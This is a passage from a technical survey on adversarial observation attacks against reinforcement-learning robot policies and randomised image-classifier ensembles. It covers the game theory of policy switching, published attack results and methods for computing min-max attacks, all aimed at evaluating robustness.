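min over ν of max over ω of J(ω, ν) = max over ω of min over ν of J(ω, ν) = 5,

where J(ω, ν) is the expected return of the mixture ω. The equality depends on the attacker being allowed to randomise. If ν has to be A, B or C, the left side is 6 and the right side is still 5, because an attacker facing a known mixture has no need to randomise. If the victim can't randomise either, the two sides never settle. A makes π2 the better policy, π2 makes B the better attack, B makes π1 the better policy, and π1 makes A the better attack again. *Randomization matters* proves that its classification game has no equilibrium either when both sides are deterministic.

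The attacker has to find the right probabilities for its own attacks as well as the victim's best mixture. Attacks A and B give the same expected return against that mixture, which has weights of 3/8 and 5/8, so an attacker trained to minimise that return may learn either one. If it then uses that attack in every episode, the victim adapts and earns 8 or 10.

### How much the attacker sees

The white-box attacker of Athalye and colleagues has full access to the classifier and the defence, but knows only the distribution of any randomness at test time. The equivalent attacker against a switching victim knows everything except which policy the victim has drawn. The following table compares the victim's return at different levels of attacker knowledge, assuming the victim responds as well as it can.

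| Attacker's position | Victim's return |
|---|---|
| Uses one deterministic attack in every episode | 6 |
| Draws an attack at random in each episode, from a fixed distribution | 5 |
| Sees the mixture before each episode, but not the drawn policy | 5 |
| Sees the drawn policy before choosing the attack | 2 |

An attacker who sees the current mixture gains only if the victim departs from the weights 3/8 and 5/8. The victim earns 4 with equal weights and 0 if it has moved entirely to π1. A learning victim departs from 3/8 and 5/8, so an attacker who can react to the mixture is more dangerous to it than it appears from the table.

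An attacker who sees the drawn policy uses A against π1 and B against π2, which holds them to 0 and 2. The victim's best response is to use π2 every time and earn 2. Randomising now only hurts, and weights of 3/8 and 5/8 would earn 5/8 × 2 = 1.25. In general, this attacker holds the victim to

max over k of min over ν of J(πₖ, ν),

which is what the most robust policy in the set would earn as a static victim. McMahan and colleagues use similar reasoning about attackers who can tamper with actions but not with observations. Such an attacker sees the victim's actual action before responding, so the victim gains nothing by randomising.

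The attacker may also be able to work out which policy is running. Two gaits can look quite different, so an attack with memory could observe the robot for a few steps and then use A or B accordingly. Suppose the delay lets the victim earn 1 more than if the attacker had known the policy from the start. This is a fourth attack, D, under which π1 earns 1 and π2 earns 3. D limits the victim to 3 without randomisation. If the attacker uses D in four fifths of episodes and B in the rest, both policies earn 2.8.

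The objective is the same as before, but the attacker has more attacks to choose from. McMahan and colleagues note that the best defence generally depends on the history of the episode, and that the attacker's best response must then depend on it too. The deterministic attacks that Liu and colleagues define don't use this history, so they can exploit what the robot's posture reveals about its current policy, but not what its earlier behaviour revealed. Tests with such attacks may therefore overestimate a switching victim's worst-case return.

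### Switching within an episode

Some victims change policy in the middle of an episode, like the one with a master policy that Havens, Jiang and Sarkar described. If the attacker knows the switching rule, it needs no new objective. The rule uses the episode's history so far to choose a policy, and that policy chooses an action, so together they form a single history-dependent policy. A victim that uses this combined policy in every episode is a static victim.

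The attacker adds the victim's remembered history to the states of its own MDP, as it would for any static victim with a memory. This can make the MDP very large, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If the victim's next choice depends only on the current observation and on which of the K policies is running, and the attacker can keep track of the running policy, the attacker's MDP has only K times as many states as it would for a victim without memory.

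The attacker must train against the combined policy, because attacks trained against the individual policies may not work on it. *Conflux-PSRO* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training agents in two-player games, illustrates this with a maze of 7 by 4 cells. A human moves one cell at a time towards a shelter, while a monster can move up to two cells in a straight line. Two of the human's policies are fairly good, but each leads into danger if the human follows it all the way. The human wins by starting with one and switching to the other at critical points.

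A victim that switches policies within an episode adds a row to the table of returns, and the values in that row need not lie between those of π1 and π2. An attack that holds both policies to a return of 0 could still fail against a victim that switches between them in time. The guarantee M(ν) therefore covers only victims that keep one policy for the whole episode. If a victim chooses between several switching rules at the start of each episode, the attacker can treat each rule as a policy and apply the min-max objective to the set of rules. If a rule depends on earlier episodes, the attacker has to plan over the whole run.

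### The limit on what switching can gain

The same mathematics limits what a defender can gain by switching policies between episodes. The first step in the argument is that one policy with memory can do everything a mixture can.

Suppose π1 always pushes left and π2 always pushes right. A victim that draws one of them at the start of each episode pushes the same way throughout. A single policy that flips a coin at every step pushes left and right at random and could do much worse. But a single policy with memory can flip a coin at the first step and then repeat its first action, which has exactly the same effect as drawing π1 or π2 at the start.

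For general policies, the equivalent policy is

π_ω(a | history) = Σₖ P(k | history) πₖ(a | history).

Here P(k | history) is the probability that the victim drew πₖ, given the observations and actions so far. It is proportional to ω(πₖ) times the probability that πₖ would have chosen those actions after those observations. The attack doesn't appear in this formula because an attacker who can't see the draw responds to a given history the same way whichever policy produced it. The single policy π_ω therefore earns the same as the mixture against every attack. Liu and colleagues prove the converse, that every history-dependent policy earns the same as some mixture of deterministic policies.

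Let V* be the highest worst-case return of any single history-dependent policy. If the attacker may randomise, then

min over ν of max over k of J(πₖ, ν) = max over ω of min over ν of J(π_ω, ν) ≤ V*.

The left side is the long-run return of a switching victim under the optimal fixed attack. The equality follows from the minimax theorem, and the inequality holds because π_ω is only one of the policies the defender could have used. So against an optimal randomised attack, a victim that learns for thousands of episodes can't do better than the best single robust policy does from the first episode.

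In the example, a static victim that draws π1 with probability 3/8 and π2 with probability 5/8 is guaranteed an average of 5, and the switching victim can't beat that under the fair mix of A and B. If a better policy exists outside the set, a static victim using it would do better than the switching victim.

More powerful learning doesn't remove the limit. Every policy is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic policies, so the minimax theorem also applies to the set of all policies. In environments with finitely many states and actions, some randomised attack therefore limits every policy to V* or less. Even a victim that retrained completely after every episode would average no more than V* against this attack.

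The switching victim's long-run return under the optimal attack on its set also has a lower limit, because the best policy in the set falls short of the best policy overall by at most the set's gap. The return is therefore between V* − gap and V*. If the set has no gap, the victim's worst-case return equals that of the best single policy.

This argument depends on memory. According to *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), most earlier work on observation attacks assumed policies that use only the current observation, but a victim that also uses past observations can detect patterns in them and may get more reward than any memoryless policy. A mixture of memoryless policies can also outperform each individual memoryless policy, because it can commit to one of its policies for a whole episode.

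"Best" here means best on average over starting states. Zhang and colleagues show that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state, because a policy sometimes has to give up return in one state to gain it in another.

### The same problem in robust optimisation

Operations researchers study a closely related problem called K-adaptability, in which a planner prepares K plans before knowing the conditions and uses the best one once they are known. Subramanyam, Gounaris and Wiesemann (2017), in *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization*, argue that this resembles how people deal with uncertainty, since they tend to make a few contingency plans rather than one for every possible future. *A K-adaptability Approach to Proton Radiation Therapy Robust Treatment Planning* (2025) applies the idea to cancer treatment, so that doctors can choose each day from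 a small set of plans according to the patient's anatomy.

If the planner makes all its decisions at once, the problem has the form

min over x₁, …, x_K of max over c of min over k of cost(xₖ, c),

where x₁ to x_K are the plans and c stands for the conditions. A defender who trains a policy set faces the same three layers with the signs reversed, because it wants high returns rather than low costs. The attacker's min-max problem consists of the two inner layers, with the policy set already fixed.

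*Approximation Guarantees for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (Kurtz, 2021) describes an earlier result that corresponds to the limit on switching. It applies when the loss is linear and the possible conditions form a convex set, so that any blend of two possible conditions is also possible. Preparing K plans and picking the best one afterwards then has the same worst-case loss as the best weighted average of at most K plans, chosen in advance. In the example, the switching victim and the best fixed mixture both earn 5 against randomised attacks because those attacks form a convex set. If the attacker can use only the three separate attacks, the set is not convex and the switching victim earns 6.

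The result also implies that extra plans eventually stop helping. If each plan consists of n yes-or-no decisions, adding plans beyond the nth can't lower the worst-case cost. Similarly, if a victim faces N deterministic attacks and their mixtures, adding policies beyond the Nth can't raise its worst-case return. This limit is little use for a robot, which faces infinitely many possible attacks.

Extra plans can be worth much more when the conditions are separate. In Kurtz's example, any single component of a network may fail, and every plan depends on some components, so no one plan works in every case. But a set of plans may contain a working plan for each failure. A victim is in a similar position when each of its policies fails under a different deterministic attack.

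The comparison is imperfect because the planner sees the conditions before choosing. A switching victim sees only its rewards, so it incurs regret while learning from them.

### Where the gains come from

Switching can still help the victim a lot against attacks that are not optimal. If the attacker uses A in every episode, the switching victim ends up earning 8, while a victim that mixes its policies with fixed weights of 3/8 and 5/8 earns 5. If the attacker always uses B, they earn 10 and 5. Even an attacker who plans for switching cannot hold the switching victim below 6 with a fixed deterministic attack, but could hold the fixed mixture to 5.

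These gains depend on different policies being best against different attacks. In one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with lava in some cells, and the attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. The usual best policy has a return of 3 without interference and −100 under the optimal observation attack. A policy that passes between the two regions has a return of 3 in both cases, so a victim using it has no reason to switch.

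Switching can also help because training is imperfect. The limit compares switching with the best possible single policy, which the defender may be unable to find. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in general. A set of imperfect policies may therefore beat the single policy that a defender can actually train, even under strong attacks.

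To explain PROTECTED's good results under PA-AD, the strongest attack in their tests, Liu and colleagues suspect that training a single robust policy often gets stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve although much better ones exist. PROTECTED requires each new policy to earn returns that the existing ones can't, which may help it escape such optima.

To check this, they trained 21 agents with each method and compared the median agent with the best one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the median agent under PA-AD scored 2,579 with the single-policy defence WocaR-PPO and 2,896 with PROTECTED. But the best WocaR-PPO agent scored 3,284, above PROTECTED's best of 3,057. The best agents were also close on Halfcheetah, at 4,579 and 4,533, and on Ant, at 4,273 and 4,406. So a single policy can do about as well as a set on these three robots, but training doesn't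 reliably find one.

Walker2d doesn't fit this pattern. PROTECTED's best agent scored 6,052 there, and the best WocaR-PPO agent only 4,239. All 21 WocaR-PPO runs may have got stuck. PA-AD may also have been further from the optimal attack on PROTECTED than from the optimal attack on a single policy, in which case part of the difference reflects a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

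## Do attacks on one model, or on the average, fail against a set of models in practice?

The three-attack example assumes that different attacks defeat different policies. The best-controlled evidence on whether trained models differ in this way comes from image classifiers. An image attack changes a single input, so researchers can run many attacks on many models with little compute.

### A game over one image

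Perdomo and Singer treat each image as a separate game. The defender picks one of n classifiers, the attacker picks a perturbation within a budget, and the attacker scores 1 if the chosen classifier mislabels the image and 0 otherwise. The attacker may randomise over perturbations, and tries to minimise the accuracy of whichever classifier does best against them.

To find the attack, they simulate a defender who learns. The method, multiplicative weights, is closely related to the rule that PROTECTED uses to update its mixture:

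1. Give every classifier a weight of 1/n.
2. Find the perturbation that fools classifiers with the largest total weight. This is the best response to the current weights.
3. Multiply the weight of every classifier that it fools by 1 − β, where β is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The finished attack draws one of the T perturbations at random, with equal probabilities.

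Weight moves towards the classifiers that earlier perturbations failed to fool, so later perturbations target them. If step 2 is exact, 4 ln n / δ² rounds bring the attack within δ of the optimum. For five classifiers and δ = 0.1 that is 644 rounds, but Perdomo and Singer ran only 30 and found that the method converges much faster than this bound.

Their main test used five networks of different designs, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They attacked 100 images that all five networks had labelled correctly, using changes too small to see. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of whichever network did best on each image, averaged over the images.

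| Attack | Average accuracy of the five networks | Accuracy of the best network on each image |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged network | 26.2% | 55% |
| Best response to equal weights | 16.2% | 36% |
| Randomised min-max attack | 15.1% | 24.2% |

The attack on a single network left at least one of the other networks correct on 99 of the 100 images. Attacking the average of the networks' outputs worked better, but a perturbation can shift the average by changing a few networks' outputs a lot while the other networks stay correct. The best response to equal weights avoids this problem because it sums a separate loss for each network, and each loss drops to zero once its network is wrong, so the attack then focuses on the networks that are still correct.

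The 24.2% uses the best network for each image, so it is not the accuracy of any one network. A switching victim has less freedom because it commits to a policy before each episode. Its closest counterpart is a defender who must use one network for all 100 images, whose best accuracy lies somewhere between the two columns. Against this defender, the randomised attack still beats the attacks on a single network and on the averaged network, since 24.2% is below both 70.2% and 26.2%. But its range of 15.1% to 24.2% overlaps with the range of 16.2% to 36% for the best response to equal weights, so the test doesn't show that randomising would help.

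### How much depends on the solver

Perdomo and Singer could compute exact best responses only for linear classifiers. They trained five on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each using a random quarter of the pixels. With three possible digits, the five classifiers can give 3⁵ = 243 combinations of answers. The perturbations that produce a given combination form a convex region, so a solver can find the smallest perturbation in each region and pick the most damaging one within the budget.

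The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier on each image.

| Attack | Digits 0, 1 and 2 | Digits 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Attack on the averaged classifier | 55% | 65% |
| Exact best response to equal weights | 30% | 34% |
| Min-max attack, approximate solver | 52% | 42% |
| Min-max attack, exact solver | 16.8% | 15% |

The attack on a single classifier left the average accuracy at 80%, so it fooled one classifier in five. On the three-digit task, raising the attack's budget from 1.3 to 40 still left the best accuracy at 99%. This is an extreme case, because the classifiers use mostly different pixels.

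The approximate solver uses gradient descent, as in the ImageNet test. Thirty rounds with it gave 52% on three digits, which is worse for the attacker than the 30% from a single exact best response. The solver's guarantee applies only when one perturbation can fool all the classifiers, and the budgets in this test didn't ensure that. An attacker with the right objective can therefore do badly if it solves step 2 poorly. No exact solver exists for the ImageNet networks, so the optimal attack there may be considerably stronger than the one that gave 24.2%.

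Perdomo and Singer call the exact best response to equal weights the best deterministic attack, and treat the drop from 30% to 16.8% as the gain from randomising. This is correct for a single image. The best classifier's accuracy on that image is 0 if a fixed perturbation fools every classifier, and 1 otherwise. The best response to equal weights is the perturbation that fools the most classifiers, so it fools all of them if any perturbation can.

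It isn't true of returns, which can take many values. In the three-attack example, the randomised attack gains 3 over the best response to equal weights (A), but 2 of that comes from using the min-max objective, so comparing only these two attacks would overstate the benefit of randomisation. In the ImageNet comparison, the solver is approximate, so later rounds may also have made up for a poor first solution.

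Exact solutions become impractical for large sets. Perdomo and Singer prove that with many linear classifiers, it is NP-complete to find a perturbation that fools classifiers with a total weight of exactly B. In their construction, each classifier depends on a different coordinate, so the attacker can fool any subset. Reaching a total of exactly B is then the subset-sum problem. But an attacker wants the highest loss, which is easy to reach in this construction by fooling every classifier. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) prove a result closer to the attacker's problem, that it is NP-hard to decide whether any perturbation reaches a given loss, even if all the weights are equal. Neither result rules out exact attacks on five linear classifiers, since 243 regions are easy to search.

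### Does randomising protect the defender?

If no single perturbation fools every classifier, a defender can benefit from choosing among them at random. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, prove that for every deterministic classifier, some mixture is more robust, provided the attacker faces a small penalty for perturbing images. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the case for randomising to attackers who face no such penalty.

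Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture. They trained one network to resist attacks, then trained a second on images perturbed to fool the first. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single robust network.

Their attack followed the gradient of the mixture's expected loss. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack can miss perturbations that work. For linear classifiers, each step of the attack is the same as a step against a single auxiliary classifier, which need not resemble any classifier in the mixture.

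An attack on the average can fail even when an attack on one model would work. Suppose an input is a point in the plane and the attacker may move it by a distance of 1. Classifier f1 fails if the horizontal shift exceeds 0.8, and f2 fails if the vertical shift exceeds 0.8. A shift of (1, 0) fools f1 and a shift of (0, 1) fools f2, so either shift halves the accuracy of a mixture that uses each classifier half the time. The averaged gradient points along the diagonal, so an attacker who follows it shifts the input by (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither classifier.

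Average accuracy is the right target here, because the mixture's weights are fixed. But accuracy jumps from 1 to 0 and has no useful gradient, so the attacker maximises a smooth loss instead. That loss can be highest on the diagonal, where both classifiers are nearly wrong but still correct. Extra random restarts can only raise the smooth loss, yet in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests the mixture was slightly more accurate against an attack with ten random restarts than against one with a single random start.

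Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one with the most weight. It adjusts the perturbation to fool the current classifier and keeps the change unless the mixture's accuracy rises. If the classifiers are linear, have two classes, and were all right to begin with, ARC always finds a harmful perturbation when one exists.

Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence with ResNet-20, a small image network. The mixture kept 61.10% accuracy under the averaged-gradient attack and 40.71% under ARC, while a single robust network kept 45.66% under a standard gradient attack. The mixture also did worse than the single network in all their other comparisons, across five network designs, four image datasets and two ways of measuring the budget. Under ARC, the best mixture had all its weight on the first network.

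Another of their tests is directly relevant to victims that switch policies. It used three networks trained with a method called DVERGE to have different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy under attacks made for the other two, but failed completely under attacks made for itself. If no perturbation could fool two of them at once, an even mixture would keep at least two thirds of its accuracy. Its accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged-gradient attack and 14.88% under ARC. Some perturbations therefore fool several of the networks, although attacks on single networks rarely produce them. A defender who tests each policy only against attacks made for the others could badly overestimate the protection that switching offers.

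### How much of the benefit is real?

Randomising can still help, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, gives an exact condition for two classifiers. Let P be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation. Randomising helps if and only if P is greater than the difference between the two classifiers' error rates under attack, and the best mixture is then half and half. For example, if both classifiers have an error rate of 50% and P is 20%, an even mixture has an error rate of 40%. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that P is hard to raise in practice because attacks tend to transfer between classifiers.

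*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) generalises this to any mixture. The mixture's error rate is the average of its members' error rates minus a term called the matching penny gap, after the coin game. To calculate the gap, take the total weight of the classifiers that the attacker can fool separately, subtract the largest weight it can fool with one perturbation, and average the result over the images. The paper also proves that with two classes, some deterministic classifier, for example one that takes a weighted vote, always does at least as well as a given mixture. This resembles the result that one policy with memory can match a mixture of policies. With more than two classes, randomisation can be crucial, according to *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia,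 Sammut and colleagues, 2025).

The 2023 follow-up also proposes a defence, BARRE, which trains each new network against attacks on the whole mixture so far. Five ResNet-20 networks trained this way kept 47.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ARC attack, compared with 41.99% for one network. Five robust networks trained independently kept 45.77%, so most of the gain came from having several networks.

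The latest reply is the lattice climber attack from the 2025 paper of the same name. It keeps a pool of classifiers that the current perturbation fools and tries to add the others one by one. Unlike ARC, it aims at the whole pool at every step, so it is better at finding perturbations that fool several classifiers together. In tests on CIFAR-10, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measured how much accuracy each mixture kept:

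| Mixture | Averaged gradient | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three DVERGE networks | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Five BARRE networks | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| Eight GAL networks | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

BARRE's accuracy was 3.8 points lower under the new attack than under ARC, a large part of the 5.4 points BARRE had gained over a single network. It is unclear how much of that gain remains, because the two papers used slightly different settings and the later one doesn't include a single network for comparison.

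The averaged gradient is sometimes the best choice, as with GAL, an older method for making networks differ. It works well when the networks share weaknesses in similar directions. No attack in the table is strongest against every mixture, so evaluators should run all of them and report the lowest accuracy.

### Do attacks transfer between policies?

Experiments on reinforcement learning agents usually test transfer to model black-box attackers, who have to build the attack on a policy other than the target. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), researchers have known since 2017 that such attacks can work on agents with a different network architecture. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks can also transfer between learning algorithms.

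He et al. used nine methods to attack agents playing the Atari game Breakout, building each attack on either the target policy itself or a substitute. One agent, trained with the algorithm DQN, scored 356 when not attacked. PA-AD lowered this to 46 when built on the target and to 98 when built on a substitute. A simple gradient attack lowered it to 34 and 118, and their own method to 7 and 28. All nine methods were weaker against all four agents when built on a substitute, but even then no agent kept more than a third of its normal score.

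The difference between the two scores roughly shows how much a victim gains by switching to a policy that the attacker didn't train against. For the DQN agent, the difference is 3% to 26% of the score lost to the attack, depending on the method, so switching would help but leave most of the damage in place.

Other recent results are similar. In *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, perturbations made for one agent were applied to the others on a simulated reaching task. The other agents fell short of the maximum score by 55% to 77% on average, depending on which agent the attack was made for. This shortfall includes any points they would have missed without an attack.

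*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) builds attacks from recordings of a policy's behavior. Across 11 pairs of independently trained policies, attacks built from recordings of a different policy harmed the victim about as much as those built from recordings of the victim itself (median ratio 1.03). In 8 of the 33 comparisons, however, the attacks built from a different policy did no better than random perturbations of the same size. Attacks also transferred unevenly in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), which tested robots that learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from reward.

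None of these experiments lets the victim choose from policies trained to have different weaknesses. PROTECTED is designed to find such policies, so attacks probably transfer less well among them. The effect can be large for image classifiers. With a smaller budget than in the table above, the lattice climber attack reduced accuracy to 1.7% for a mixture of three ordinary networks, but only to 31.2% for a mixture of three DVERGE networks.

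### From one image to a whole episode

The game has the same basic structure for episodes as for images, but some of the simple rules for images no longer hold, because a return can take many values rather than just right or wrong. For example, with two classifiers, either an even mixture or a single classifier is always optimal, but the best mixture in the three-attack example is 3/8 and 5/8.

Schott and colleagues note that perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along a trajectory, which doesn't happen in image classification. This could help an attacker who alternates between the weaknesses of several policies, as attack C does, because a robot that falls once may lose the rest of the episode. Such an attack might therefore make two policies fail even if no single perturbation fools both.

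But the passage of time can also make an attack on one policy transfer badly to another. The attack is trained in the states that its target visits. A different policy soon reaches other states, where the attack has had little training and may choose poor perturbations. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because they all start from the same image.

The flaw in the averaged-gradient attack applies only partly to reinforcement learning. An attack trained on the victim's reward, such as SA-RL, optimises the return directly, so it doesn't need a smooth stand-in for accuracy. An attack that pushes the actions of several policies away from their normal choices at each step does use a stand-in, and could settle on a perturbation between the policies' weaknesses, as the diagonal shift does. Training on reward can also stop at a poor solution. A switching victim's high return under attack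 is therefore convincing evidence of robustness only if the tester has trained strong attacks against the whole policy set.

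## How can the min-max attack be computed for reinforcement learning victims?

An attack on a policy set has to minimise M(ν), the highest return that any policy in the set earns under attack ν. A solver can handle the equivalent problem exactly for five linear classifiers and one image. But a robot's attacker has to choose a false state up to a thousand times per episode, and can measure returns only by running the simulator. Liu and colleagues suggest extending SA-RL and PA-AD, two existing methods for attacking a single policy, with a search for the victim's best policy.

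### Training an attack on one policy

In SA-RL, Zhang and colleagues use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a neural network to shift the state that the victim observes. PPO collects a batch of steps under the current attack, estimates which shifts led to lower victim rewards than expected, and makes those shifts more likely.

SA-RL only has to run the victim, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's network. But the results depend heavily on learning rates and similar settings. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attacks with different settings on each agent and reported the lowest return.

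The search also becomes harder as the state grows. For Ant, SA-RL has to choose 111 numbers at every step, although the victim's action consists of only eight torques. Many different shifts lead to the same action, and PA-AD avoids searching through them by splitting each decision in two:

1. A neural network, the director, reads the true state and picks a target action for the victim.
2. A solver, the actor, looks for the permitted false state that brings the victim's action closest to the target. It uses the gradients of the victim's own network.

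Only the director learns by trial and error, and for Ant it chooses eight numbers instead of 111. In principle, this does not weaken the attack, because the director can target whatever action the strongest attack would cause, and the actor can make the victim take that action.

Sun and colleagues prove a corresponding result for victims that choose at random among finitely many actions. For these victims, the director picks a direction in which to change the action probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far in that direction as the budget allows. The attack loses nothing by going that far, because when the probabilities in a single state change along a straight line, the victim's value never switches between rising and falling. One end of the line is therefore at least as bad for the victim as any point in between.

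Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on undefended agents:

| Robot | Numbers in the state | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Halfcheetah | 17 | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |

SA-RL was stronger only on Halfcheetah. PA-AD's advantage was much larger on video games, where the state is an image. After the same number of training steps, SA-RL reduced a Pong agent's score from its normal 21 to 20, while PA-AD reduced it to −21, the lowest possible.

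More recent methods also narrow the search. Wang and colleagues attack camera images that each consist of 12,288 numbers. Their method first collects perturbations that lower the victim's own prediction of future reward, then extracts the 32 directions that best describe them. While the agent runs, the attacker searches only combinations of these 32 directions. On a simulated walking task, this lowered the reward by 26%, more than any of the five methods they compared it with. A method by He and colleagues trains a transformer on recorded attacks, so that each perturbation takes both recent and older parts of the episode into account. They report an improvement of about 3% over earlier attacks trained on reward. Both methods still attack a single fixed policy.

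### The alternating procedure

To attack a policy set, Liu and colleagues propose alternating between finding the victim's best policy and updating the attack:

1. Run each of the K policies for several episodes under the current attack and average its returns.
2. Select the policy with the highest average.
3. Update the attack once to lower that policy's return, using SA-RL or PA-AD.
4. Return to step 1.

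PROTECTED's training contains a similar loop, except that its attack also tries to favour a new policy over the existing ones.

A small change in the attack doesn't change which policy is best unless two are nearly tied, so M(ν) rises and falls with the best policy's return, and each update can ignore the other policies.

In the three-attack example, suppose the attacker uses A with probability q and B otherwise. π1 then earns 10(1 − q) and π2 earns 2 + 6q. At each update, the attacker moves q against the slope of the best policy's return, by 0.01 times that slope. If π2 is best, the slope is 6 and q falls by 0.06. If π1 is best, the slope is −10 and q rises by 0.10. Starting from q = 0.9, some of the updates are:

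| Update | q | π1 earns | π2 earns | Change in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 7.4 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.6 | 7.04 | −0.06 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 4.6 | 5.24 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 5.2 | 4.88 | +0.10 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 4.2 | 5.48 | −0.06 |

An attacker training against π2 alone would keep lowering q to 0, where π1 earns 10. The alternating procedure starts raising q again once it falls below 0.5. From then on q stays between 0.44 and 0.60, so the victim's best return is never above 5.6, compared with 5 under the optimal attack. Smaller steps bring the victim's best return closer to 5.

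We can also find the victim's best mixture from the movement of q. In the long run, the downward steps of 0.06 and the upward steps of 0.10 have to cancel, so five out of every eight updates are against π2 and three are against π1. The same proportions, 5/8 on π2 and 3/8 on π1, are the weights that guarantee the victim a return of 5.

With a real robot, the averages in step 2 are noisy. PROTECTED's returns on Walker2d under PA-AD had a standard deviation of 857. If each policy's returns vary that much between episodes, the difference between two ten-episode averages has a standard error of about 380, and the attacker will often confuse policies whose returns are a few hundred apart. These mistakes usually do little harm, because the selected policy is still nearly as good as the best one and later updates can correct them.

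### What convergence theory guarantees

The relevant theory comes from Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*. They study problems of the form

min over x of max over y of f(x, y),

where f may have any number of hills and valleys in x but must be concave in y, which means that it has no separate peaks in that direction. Attack training fits this form. x stands for the parameters of the attack network and y for the victim's mixture ω, and the expected return is linear in ω, which is a simple case of concavity.

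Their guarantee concerns stationary points, which are usually defined as points where the slope is zero. M(ν) has kinks where the best policy changes, so a slightly broader definition is needed. In the example, the slope at q = 0.5 is −10 on the left and 6 on the right. The point still counts as stationary because a weighted average of the two slopes, with weights 3/8 and 5/8, is zero.

Lin and colleagues analyse a method that updates x and y together, with much smaller steps for x so that y can adjust as x changes. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to get within a tolerance ε of a stationary point, or 1/ε⁸ if the gradients are noisy estimates. Halving ε can therefore multiply the number of evaluations by 64, or by 256 with noisy gradients. Lin and colleagues list bounds of the same order for the alternating procedure, which finds the best y before each step in x. With exact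 gradients, more complicated methods need only about 1/ε³ evaluations. *Efficient Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2025) is a more recent example of research on this class of problems.

A stationary point may be a weak attack. Finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general, so training can end at an attack that no small change improves, even when a very different one would do far more damage.

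The guarantee also covers only some point the method visits, not necessarily the last one. An attacker should therefore save the attack at intervals during training, then test the saved versions against all K policies.

The theory's assumptions may also fail for robots. The theory requires f to change smoothly with x, but a slightly larger shift in an observation can turn a stumble into a fall. Randomness in the attack during training makes such jumps less abrupt. The theory also requires the noisy gradients to be correct on average, and PPO's updates generally aren't, because PPO restricts large changes and relies on a learned prediction of future reward. The theory is a good reason to try the alternating procedure, but it can't predict how many steps an attack on a robot will need.

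### How to represent a randomised attack

The attacker in the example could adjust q directly, but SA-RL's network has no such parameter. If the trained network maps each true state to one false state, it can represent only deterministic attacks. The best deterministic attack in the example is C, which leaves the victim with 6 instead of 5. Blending A and B doesn't help, because their opposite shifts would cancel.

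A randomised attack has to keep to one choice for the whole episode, but during training SA-RL's network chooses a new random shift at every step. Over a thousand steps, it could shift the tilt forwards about half the time and backwards the other half, which is more like C than like a coin flip between A and B.

One way to do this is to draw a random seed at the start of each episode, as in Liu and colleagues' definition, and feed it into the network along with the state. If the seed is either 0 or 1, the network could learn A when it is 0 and B when it is 1. With 20 equally likely seeds, the network could represent any probabilities that are multiples of 5%.

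The network may learn to ignore the seed, though, because each update pushes the attack in the same direction for both seeds, towards B when π2 is best and towards A when π1 is best. Training probably has to start from a network that already behaves differently for different seeds.

Another option is to save many attacks and draw one of them for each episode, as Perdomo and Singer did with perturbations of images. The attacker simulates a victim that adjusts its mixture ωᵗ by multiplicative weights, and trains a new attack νᵗ against each mixture. Let v be the value of the game. No mixture guarantees the victim more than v, so each attack holds its mixture to v + δ or less, where δ is the training error. The simulated victim therefore averages at most v + δ. The best single policy in hindsight exceeds this average by the victim's average regret. If ν̄ draws one of the T attacks with equal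 probability, then

M(ν̄) ≤ v + δ + average regret.

The simulated victim can test all K policies in every round, so it learns faster than EXP3. A standard bound on its average regret is H √(ln K / (2T)), which is 0.16H for five policies and 30 attacks. The attacker has to draw one complete network for each episode, because averaging the networks' outputs could cancel the shifts.

The double oracle method, which dates from 2003, tries to find a good mix with fewer attacks. In its general form both players add strategies, but here the victim's policies are fixed and only the list of attacks grows:

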